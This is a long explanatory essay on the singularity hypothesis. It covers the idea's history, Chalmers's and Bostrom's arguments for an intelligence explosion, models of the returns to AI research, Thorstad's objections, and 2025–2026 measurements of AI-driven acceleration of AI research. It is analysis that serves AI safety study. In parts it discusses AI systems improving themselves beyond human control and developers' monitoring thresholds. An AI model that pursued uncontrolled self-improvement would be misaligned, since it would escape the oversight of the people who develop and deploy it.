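# Is the technological singularity the right frame for the future of AI? The arguments, and the alternatives of plural technologies and regional orders

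## What is the technological singularity, and what does it mean to use it as a frame?

The technological singularity is a predicted break in history, when machine intelligence would exceed human intelligence and then rapidly outgrow it. Those who predict it think life afterward would be too different from life today for anyone now to foresee much of it. They usually expect it to come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes their successors better, the successors do the same work faster, and the loop repeats. A period when this loop sharply accelerates progress is called an intelligence explosion. It would produce superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task.

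Some people think this prospect is the right starting point for thinking about AI. Others think it is improbable, essentially religious, or an excuse for a race to dominate the world. They disagree partly about facts, but much of the disagreement arises because "singularity" refers to three different ideas: that technology keeps accelerating, that the future becomes unpredictable beyond some point, and that machines will set off an intelligence explosion.

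### Where the idea comes from

The term "singularity" comes from mathematics. The function 1/x has a singularity at zero, because it grows past any finite number as x shrinks towards zero and has no value at zero itself. Physicists borrowed the term for the centre of a black hole, where density in theory becomes infinite. Around it lies the event horizon, a surface that hides whatever is inside from anyone outside.

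Histories of the singularity as an event in human affairs usually start with the mathematician John von Neumann, but the evidence for his part in it is thin. Ulam (1958) gave the matter one sentence in *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his late friend. He recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in history, "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". The sentence doesn't mention computers or thinking machines, and the remark just before it concerns von Neumann's fear that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science. Ulam doesn't present the phrase as a direct quotation, so the word "singularity" may be his own. He also told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that he had written the first draft of the memoir in haste (Ulam, 1957).

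Later writers have still read machines into it. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a critical essay in the magazine Noema, attributes to von Neumann the idea of machines that improve their own design until they reach superhuman ability. That idea came from other people. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of such arguments, cites Alan Turing's 1951 forecast that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. It credits the idea of an intelligence explosion to the mathematician I. J. Good, who gave a first version in 1959.

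A widely quoted version of the argument comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The argument fills a few sentences, and most of the paper is a theory of how the brain stores meaning and memory, which Good thought people had to understand before building the machine. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

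*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a lecture for a NASA symposium, combined Good's mechanism with the word attributed to von Neumann. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist who also wrote science fiction, had noticed that writers who tried to extrapolate honestly kept running into "an opaque wall across the future". He explained that forecasts depend on models, which all assume that nothing is more intelligent than humans. Animals adapt at the speed of natural selection, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such experiments faster still would be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond animals, and the old models would have to be discarded. Vinge thought AI was only one way to reach superhuman intelligence. Computer networks might "wake up", people might merge with their computers, or biologists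 might improve the brain. But he insisted that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and thought von Neumann had meant only ordinary progress. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge also argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else makes it first.

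In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the rate of technical innovation doubles every decade and the power of information technology about every year, so the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. He called this trend the law of accelerating returns and traced it back through the evolution of life to the first atoms. The book also includes Good's loop, but Kurzweil treats machines that redesign themselves as a way to keep the old trend going after it has become too fast for unaided people. He asks the reader to imagine 1,000 scientists, each 1,000 times more intelligent than today's and thinking 1,000 times faster. A calendar year would be like a millennium to them, and they would use some of that time to make themselves more intelligent still.

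Kurzweil's famous date for the singularity is 2045. In the questions and answers that accompany the book, he picks it as the year when newly created nonbiological intelligence will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. It is hard to see why that multiple should matter. AI Impacts raised this objection in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, arguing that Kurzweil expects human-level hardware and software by 2029, and that the upheavals he forecasts for the early 2030s look disruptive enough to be called a singularity.

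According to the publisher Penguin's summary of Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade, become superintelligent during the 2030s, and connect directly to human brains by 2045. Only the last step is called the "Singularity". Publishers Weekly quotes a passage that describes this connection as brain–computer interfaces that add layers of virtual neurons in the cloud to the user's neocortex. The 2005 book already describes the singularity as the culmination of a merger between biological thinking and technology, although *Three AI Futures*, in Communications of the ACM, treats the merger as a friendlier replacement for that book's picture of machines that supplant humanity. Kurzweil differs more clearly from Vinge, because they use "singularity" for different events. Vinge defines it as the arrival of greater-than-human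 intelligence, which Kurzweil's timetable puts a decade or more before 2045.

### Three meanings that come apart

Acceleration is a claim about a trend, and one can believe in it without considering intelligent machines. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of the assumptions behind long-range AI forecasts, gives the example of the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction, and he later extended it to thought itself. He expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Someone today could believe in the same trend, expect human engineers to keep driving it, and deny that there will ever be an intelligence explosion. Vinge doubted that this combination could last. He thought that if nobody automated hardware design, the work would become too complex for the designers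 and the curve would level off, leaving a golden age with very powerful computers but no further progress.

Steady acceleration does not produce a singularity in the mathematician's sense. A quantity that doubles every decade is finite on every date, whereas 1/(T − t) passes every finite value as the time t approaches the date T. Kurzweil's curves are exponential, or "double" exponential where the growth rate itself grows exponentially, and both kinds stay finite. He acknowledges that there is no mathematical rupture, only growth so steep that it would look like one to people who had not enhanced their brains. Since the curves don't determine a date for the singularity, somebody has to choose a threshold, as he did with his factor of a billion.

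An intelligence explosion, by contrast, is a claim about a mechanism, and Good's argument for it uses no trend. Suppose that technology in general has been slowing down for decades, and that after many failures one laboratory nevertheless builds a machine that is better than any human at designing machines. Good's reasoning would then apply just as it would at the end of a long boom. So a person can reject every one of Kurzweil's charts and still expect the explosion. (Whether the mechanism would in fact run away is another matter, since each improvement might be harder to find than the one before.)

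The horizon is a claim about what people can know. Kurzweil accepts the explosion but denies that the horizon is opaque. He found it "difficult, although not impossible" to look beyond it, and pointed out that physicists have worked out a good deal about the inside of black holes without visiting one. There could also be a horizon without an explosion. Vinge distinguished a mind that only runs faster than a human one from a mind of a different order, and remarked that a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight. If human engineers slowly built one mind that stood to us as we stand to the dog, and it never designed a successor, there would be no explosion, but people would still be in a poor position to forecast what it would do.

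These three meanings are a simplification. Fisher and Severini cite a count by the researcher Anders Sandberg of nine overlapping theories, and they list Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines as an important one in its own right. But three are enough to show the most common mistake, which is to offer evidence for one meaning as if it supported another. A chart of falling computing costs is evidence of acceleration, but it is weak evidence that machines will take over the design of machines, and no evidence that the results will defy prediction. Similarly, anyone who takes the horizon strictly can't consistently promise an end to disease, or extinction, beyond it. Vinge partly admitted this when he wrote that he had only analogies to offer for what would come after.

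### The hypothesis and the frame

The singularity hypothesis is the factual claim that a break of this kind will, or may well, happen. The singularity frame is the habit of organising thought and policy about AI around that break, whether or not anyone has established the hypothesis. People who use the frame look to the break to decide which facts about AI deserve attention, who counts as an actor, and what should be done.

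People hold the hypothesis with different degrees of confidence. Fisher and Severini class Vinge and Kurzweil as "strong transformationalists", who think the change is inevitable. They class the philosopher Nick Bostrom as a "weak" one, who thinks it likely if present trends continue and superintelligence turns out to be feasible. They contrast both groups with the sceptics. Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute is fundamentally a philosophical disagreement about how history and technology work, and that technical expertise does little to settle it. That seems right about forecasts for the end of the century, but less convincing about the next few years, since people can measure whether AI systems are now speeding up AI research.

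Good and Vinge agreed on the mechanism but drew nearly opposite lessons from it, which shows how little the hypothesis settles about the frame. Good opened his paper by declaring that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", which is a reason to hurry. A Gizmodo article complains that people who quote Good almost always leave this sentence out. They also tend to omit his condition that the machine be docile, and Kurzweil's epigraph from Good stops just before it. Vinge thought human extinction was possible and looked for ways to nudge the process in a kinder direction. He had hoped that teams of people and computers would be a safer path than AI alone, but by the end of his lecture he could say only that they might give people more options.

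O'Sullivan's essay attacks the frame on all three counts: attention, actors and conduct. He argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI systems already affect, such as the warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm directs. His evidence includes the American Executive Order 14110 (since revoked), which mentioned labour and discrimination but, in his reading, placed its firmest duties on developers of very large models. He also argues that the frame benefits company heads, who warn of a danger while building it and so become its indispensable guardians, and that it leads to a race, because each firm can point to a less careful rival as a reason not to slow down.

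Some of these claims about effects are easy to believe. O'Sullivan also claims that the effects are intended, but he offers much less support for that. Even if all of these claims were true, they wouldn't refute the hypothesis, because a belief can be true and also convenient for the people who hold it.

Someone can also accept the hypothesis without using the frame. An economist might think an intelligence explosion fairly likely but conclude that it is useless as a guide to policy if nobody can predict what comes after it. Conversely, a civil servant might put the chance at a few per cent and still plan around it, as people insure houses that will probably never burn down.

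### Four tests, and the rival pictures

A hypothesis stands or falls by the evidence. A frame needs a wider examination, and four questions cover most of it:

1. Is its core claim likely?
2. What does it show, and what does it hide?
3. What conduct does it encourage?
4. Does it still help if its core claim is false?

How likely the core claim is depends on which claim is meant. "The singularity will come by 2045" could be about computing power or about brain implants, and the evidence for the two is different. Any frame leaves things out, so a critic of the frame has to argue that it leaves out something important and that people act worse because they don't see it.

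Fisher and Severini point out that believing in a coming transformation creates pressure to be the first to achieve it. If enough people share Vinge's view that a ban only lets someone else get there first, no one will try one, and the view will look correct. A frame can therefore help bring about the world it describes, in which case the fact that its predictions came true would be a poor argument for having adopted it.

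The last question matters most to anyone who is unsure about the first. Some measures that the singularity frame recommends, such as requiring AI companies to report accidents, would be worth having in any case. Others, such as a crash programme to reach superintelligence before a rival does, make sense only if the break is real and near, and could do great harm if it is not. A frame may do well on one question and badly on another, because an accurate forecast can encourage reckless behaviour and a mistaken one can lead to useful precautions.

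There are several other ways to frame the future of AI. In one, AI is many separate systems that spread slowly through society as institutions and habits adjust to them. The philosopher Yuk Hui argues for technodiversity, meaning several technological traditions with different aims and ways of knowing, instead of a single path that every society must follow. A more political alternative is regional orders, in which states or groups of states build and govern AI for themselves and no single power runs it for the world. *Three AI Futures* describes two more: a utopia in which automation makes food, energy and goods almost free, and an economy full of autonomous AI agents that provide useful services.

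## Why might AI progress run away, and why might it not?

I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would go on to design even better ones. Whether this leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how large each improvement is and how long it takes, and Good didn't work out either. If each new machine improves on the last by less and takes longer to build, machines will keep designing better ones, but progress will dwindle.

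### An argument in three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to state the reasoning so that opponents could see exactly what they had to deny. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++", or superintelligence, exceeds the cleverest human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. The premises are:

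1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. All three hold only if there are no "defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. He thought the most likely defeater was that people, or the machines themselves, would not want to continue.

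Chalmers offers two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan should be able to do it much faster. Chalmers considers only what such a machine can do, so whether it would be conscious doesn't matter here.

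The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children cleverer. Simulating a brain has a similar drawback, because a perfect copy is only as clever as the original. But programmers can nearly always improve programs and learning algorithms. Chalmers calls these "extendible" methods, and expects that AI will either come from one or soon help people find one.

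The argument depends most on its third premise, which rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers, intelligence grows a hundredfold after 49 generations. But if the gains are 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, halving each time, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Chalmers regarded diminishing returns of this kind as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He answered that small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what people design. Alan Turing designed a computer, for example, whereas an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

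That example can't support the premise. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that it is a single observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Sceptics can agree that returns were high then and still expect them to fall. He also points out that the example is about design ability, while the thesis is about intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

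Chalmers has a reply to the second point, which is a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It needs some ability, perhaps programming, for which better programmers create better programmers in at least the same proportion. Improving that ability must also improve others, such as the ability to do science. The proportionality has to hold only until the systems reach superintelligence. This is a better argument, but there still isn't much evidence for the proportionality.

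It also does little to establish how fast the increase would happen. If each 10 per cent step took five years, the hundredfold increase would take about 240 years, too slow to count as an explosion. Chalmers assumes that the steps would be quick because the machines would run on much faster hardware than the brain.

### Putting a rate on it

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), as Thorstad summarises it, gives the rate at which machine intelligence changes as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence.

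When the machine designs its own improvements, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the machine, stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, though perhaps quite slowly. Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming that recalcitrance equals 1/I, where I is the machine's intelligence, so that every gain makes the next one easier. In his worked example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

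To explain why recalcitrance would fall like that, Bostrom appealed to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He supposed that the capacity of AI systems had been doubling every 18 months while the effort people put into them stayed roughly constant. Thorstad replies that the research effort behind each doubling of chip capacity rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that chip capacity isn't the same as intelligence.

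Thorstad also finds Bostrom's other reasons unconvincing. Engineers could speed up a simulated brain, give an AI the whole Library of Congress to read, or run it on more chips. These would probably all help for a while, but nothing suggests that they would keep helping over many orders of magnitude. Bostrom also mentions that a single clever insight might produce superintelligence, or that an AI might become general enough to take over its own improvement. Thorstad thinks these suggestions do little more than restate the hope they are supposed to justify.

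He is right about the history, but an explosion needs much less than Bostrom assumed.

### When doublings speed up

In a simple model of AI progress, A is the quality of AI software, S is the total research effort that has gone into it so far, and A = S^r. Each time S doubles, software quality doubles r times. Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software gets more research out of the same chips, so S grows at a rate equal to A.

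For A to double, S has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. The research workforce has also doubled, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 = 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the last.

| r | Research needed, relative to the previous doubling | Time needed, relative to the previous doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 | Progress slows down |
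| 1 | 2 | 1 | Exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 1.59 | 0.79 | Infinitely many doublings in 4.8 times the length of the first |
| 3 | 1.26 | 0.63 | Infinitely many doublings in 2.7 times the length of the first |

If r = 1.5 and the first doubling takes 30 days, the next three take 24, 19 and 15 days, and the whole infinite series takes about 145 days. This allows for diminishing returns, since each doubling needs 59 per cent more research than the last. Doublings still speed up because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Bostrom's assumption corresponds to an infinite r, where doublings never get harder.

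If r is below 1, progress slows down, but it may do so gradually. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) give an example where r = 0.7 and software takes one month to double the first time. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year and much more slowly after that. They think this is roughly as fast as AI improves now from better software, better chips and higher spending together. The one-month figure is a guess, based on the idea that a company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers as soon as AI could replace them. That initial jump in speed doesn't depend on r, which determines only whether progress then accelerates further.

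Software cannot improve without limit, because a fixed stock of chips can run only a finite number of different algorithms and signals take time to travel through the hardware. As software approaches the best that the chips can run, r has to fall below 1 and eventually to zero. If r stayed at 1.5 and the first doubling took a month, software would be a thousand times better after 4.4 months and a million times better about two weeks later. A ceiling at a thousandfold improvement would therefore hardly change the date of the explosion, but it would greatly limit how good the software became. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* treats the distance to this ceiling as a separate quantity to estimate.

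Eth and Davidson suspect that the limit on AI progress is far away. Humans are probably the first species clever enough to do science, and there's no reason the first should be the cleverest possible. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest AI training runs in early 2025 used nearly a hundred times as many. That suggests AI could learn much more efficiently, if the brain estimate is roughly right.

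### What the value of r might be

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research behind it has grown. They usually measure improvement by how much less computing power it takes to get the same result.

Eth and Davidson consider the estimate for image-recognition programs the most relevant. Epoch, a research group, measured effort by counting the people publishing papers on image recognition, and estimated a median r of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of program were 0.8 (computer chess), 1.1 (linear programming), 1.6 (the data needed for reinforcement learning) and 3.5 (solvers for logic problems).

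Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures. They might double r to count improvements made after a model's main training, and double it again for new abilities that efficiency figures miss, which gives a range of about 1 to 4. They cut this to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more computing power every year, while the loop in the model has a fixed amount. They put the chance of an explosion on fixed hardware, if nobody steps in to prevent it, at between 30 and 60 per cent. These adjustments are mostly judgement, and they change the answer more than the measurements do. The follow-up paper does not provide independent support, since Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that both papers rely heavily on one set of estimates, by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024).

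*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports newer estimates by Ho and Whitfill, whose central values for r are between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI would be progressing ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. Chan's co-authors include senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, who have a stake in the outcome, and prominent academics who worry about it. Chan and colleagues say that the data are limited and the uncertainty is substantial.

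A deeper problem is that using a single r assumes more researchers can substitute for better ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this absurdly implies enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency (how much research AI gets out of a unit of computing power) from capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all). If only efficiency improves, research is held up by the tasks that only humans can do, while if only capability improves, the same amount of automated labour is spread over more tasks.

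The model has a separate version of r for each. Suppose that a 1 per cent advance in AI technology raises efficiency by η per cent and shrinks the share of human-only tasks by μ per cent. Let β measure how quickly ideas get harder to find, and let λ, which is at most 1, allow for researchers duplicating each other's work. The returns are then:

- for efficiency, λη/β
- for capability, λμ/((1 − σ)β)

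Here σ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. An explosion occurs only if both returns exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability, using the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete, and 1.07 for efficiency. The ranges are wide (0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency). Tadepalli ran the model many times with inputs drawn from the plausible values, and 49 per cent of the runs produced an explosion.

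The 49 per cent depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves, and published estimates of how fast it has been improving differ by a factor of ten. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80 per cent of the runs. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress exploded, whereas 85 per cent of the fastest fifth did. People who disagree about the explosion may therefore be disagreeing largely about the rate of efficiency progress, which is badly measured.

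### Whether scarce computing power stops the loop

Tadepalli's model covers only the computing power that runs the automated researchers. The researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a million of them would be little use if they all had to wait for the same chips.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes a first attempt to measure how far extra thinking can replace extra computing power, and its two models give opposite answers. In the basic model, thinking and computing power are strong substitutes, so the self-improvement loop could accelerate on fixed hardware. In the second, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they are strong complements, so adding researchers without adding chips achieves almost nothing. The data on computing power and wages are thin, but better data alone wouldn't settle the question, because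 the models rest on different assumptions about what kind of experiment research requires.

The dispute is over whether small experiments can show what will work in large systems. Eth and Davidson think they often can. OpenAI predicted some properties of its model GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and automated researchers could plan experiments more carefully, catch bugs before running them, and stop them as soon as the result was clear. But a technique that works in a small model may fail in a much larger one. Eth and Davidson also admit that past researchers may have been making easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware. If hardware stayed fixed, there would be no new scales, and r could be well below its historical value. Chan and colleagues call the evidence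 mixed, which seems fair.

Training also takes time, often months for a large model. This objection is weaker, because developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first run takes two months and each later run takes three quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into eight months. Developers can't use the same gains to make the models better, so shortening training would delay an explosion and could prevent one if r were only slightly above 1.

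### Five grounds for doubt

Thorstad finds faults in Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments. He grants that AI may come close to human intelligence, but also gives five reasons to doubt that it would then grow explosively.

One reason is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back, so the remaining fish are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in America. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't help, because the remaining ideas would still be hard to find.

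This is true, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. In the case of Moore's law, one of Thorstad's main examples, research effort rose eighteenfold over 43 years, or about four doublings, while chip capacity doubled about 21 times. That gives an r of around 5. Eth and Davidson report values between 5 and 7 for hardware, though they think these may be somewhat too high. Chip research got much harder, but its returns were still far above what an explosion would need if chips could design and manufacture their successors without delay. The objection still holds in that r must fall at some point, and we can't tell when from past data.

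Thorstad's second reason is bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit and the last tenth not at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. The best reply is that the last tenth may shrink. In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every research task, yet progress can still explode if the share left to humans shrinks fast enough. Whether it would is uncertain, and Chan and colleagues say there are no data yet on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

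The third objection is physical limits. Thorstad mentions the heat that dense chips produce, factories that cost billions of dollars, and transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. These are good reasons to doubt that Kurzweil's hardware curves can be extended indefinitely, but they have much less force against an intelligence explosion that comes from better software on existing chips. Software gains would also have a limit, and the objection would be stronger if that limit were low.

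Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasts and predictions of how proteins fold. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

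Whether AI progress runs away depends partly on the scale used to measure it. In chess, a lead of 400 rating points means odds of roughly ten to one, so a steady rise in ratings is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers conceded that his argument could succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another. Eth and Davidson avoid the problem by measuring software by how much research it gets done. They count an improvement as a doubling if it helps as much as running twice as many copies would. This measure is enough to make sense of the feedback loop, but it weakens the link with superintelligence, because AI that does a thousand times as much AI research might be only somewhat better at diplomacy or medicine.

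Finally, Thorstad argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He notes that world population grew faster than exponentially for much of the twentieth century, and a famous 1960 model predicted it would become infinite by 2026. But growth slowed, and the United Nations expects the population to level off at around 11 billion.

The larger the predicted explosion, the more evidence the prediction needs. An r slightly above 1 is not an extraordinary claim, since several of the published estimates are in that region, and it would be enough for progress to accelerate for a while. It is a much stronger claim that growth will continue until machines are as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, and the comparison with population is a good one for that claim. Population growth did accelerate, but nobody could have told from a correct measurement of it in 1960 that the acceleration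 was about to stop. Tadepalli's 49 per cent has the same weakness, because it assumes that the returns to research stay the same however advanced the technology becomes.

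## What do measurements from 2025 and 2026 show?

In an intelligence explosion, each doubling of the length of tasks that AI can do would take less time than the one before, because AI would be doing more of the research. Fast progress alone is not a sign of this. If task length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, but that growth is still exponential. Exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart, while an explosion would make a line that keeps bending upwards. A single bend could have other causes, such as a better training method or a sudden rise in spending.

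People also use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. In July METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, published a note by two economists who contributed to Cunningham and colleagues' paper *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The two economists point out that some people use the term whenever AI helps to improve AI at all. Others reserve it for help that makes growth faster than exponential, or for AI that does the whole job alone. In the weakest sense, recursive self-improvement has plainly begun. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the term only for AI that designs and develops its successor without people. Anthropic writes that it hasn't got that far.

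### How fast AI is improving

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. On its scale, exponential growth in ability appears as a steady rise in points. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's in-house version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025. This difference isn't good evidence of acceleration, because it is small and the two figures come from different versions of the index and cover different periods.

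METR's "time horizon" has units that are easier to picture. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates each model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 per cent chance of success. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore succeeds about half the time on test tasks that take people two hours. The figure doesn't measure how long the model itself works, and it doesn't mean that the model can do whatever a person can do in two hours.

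*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for several leading models. The doubling times in the last column are calculated using the release dates.

| Model | Release | 50 per cent time horizon | Doubling time since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
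| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

This looks like acceleration, but the estimate in the bottom row is very unreliable. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the doubling time since GPT-5 could be from about six weeks to eight months. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few tasks that could establish its upper limit. The later Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, and Anthropic quotes METR's warning that this was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

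The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The slow stretch from GPT-4 to o1 lies mostly in the easy region, so the speed-up after o1 may be larger than the doubling times suggest. But the speed-up need not have come from AI doing research. o1 was OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, and the new method could have raised the pace by itself.

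In November 2026 METR added tasks that take people far longer, including more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage of them. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

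Tasks at work are also messier than tasks in a test. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with the success rates that OpenAI and Google have published for AI on their own staff's work. He estimates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview had already reached the same success rate on tasks of 4 hours. Some gap is expected, because METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the field might finish up to ten times sooner. But Naam thinks the gap is larger than this difference in expertise would explain, and that it is growing.

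His choice of 80 per cent makes a great difference. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a series of reports on the company's own research, estimates how often coding agents finish a task unaided. Between March and October the estimated rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. On a METR-style curve fitted to these figures, the 50 per cent horizon rises from about 50 minutes to about two and a quarter hours, doubling roughly every five months. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

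This calculation is rough because it draws a curve from only two points, and the 80 per cent figures lie far outside them. But it suggests how both sides could be right. Agents may have become much better at finishing long jobs without becoming much more dependable on short ones. That would be fast progress, but of limited use to a company that wants to stop checking the work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI also warns that some of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate.

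### Whether the pace is rising

Anthropic has promised additional security and monitoring by the time AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In a public risk report in August 2026, it called the speed-up from AI significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was less sure in the private version of the report. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it conceded that the true figure might exceed two. METR read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

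METR's staff also spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its employees. They published their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. Their main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true factor was closer to 1.3 or 3, according to a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

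The best public evidence for this is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. It may have fallen because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models. Naam's simpler explanation for much of the public record is that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, since a company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier does.

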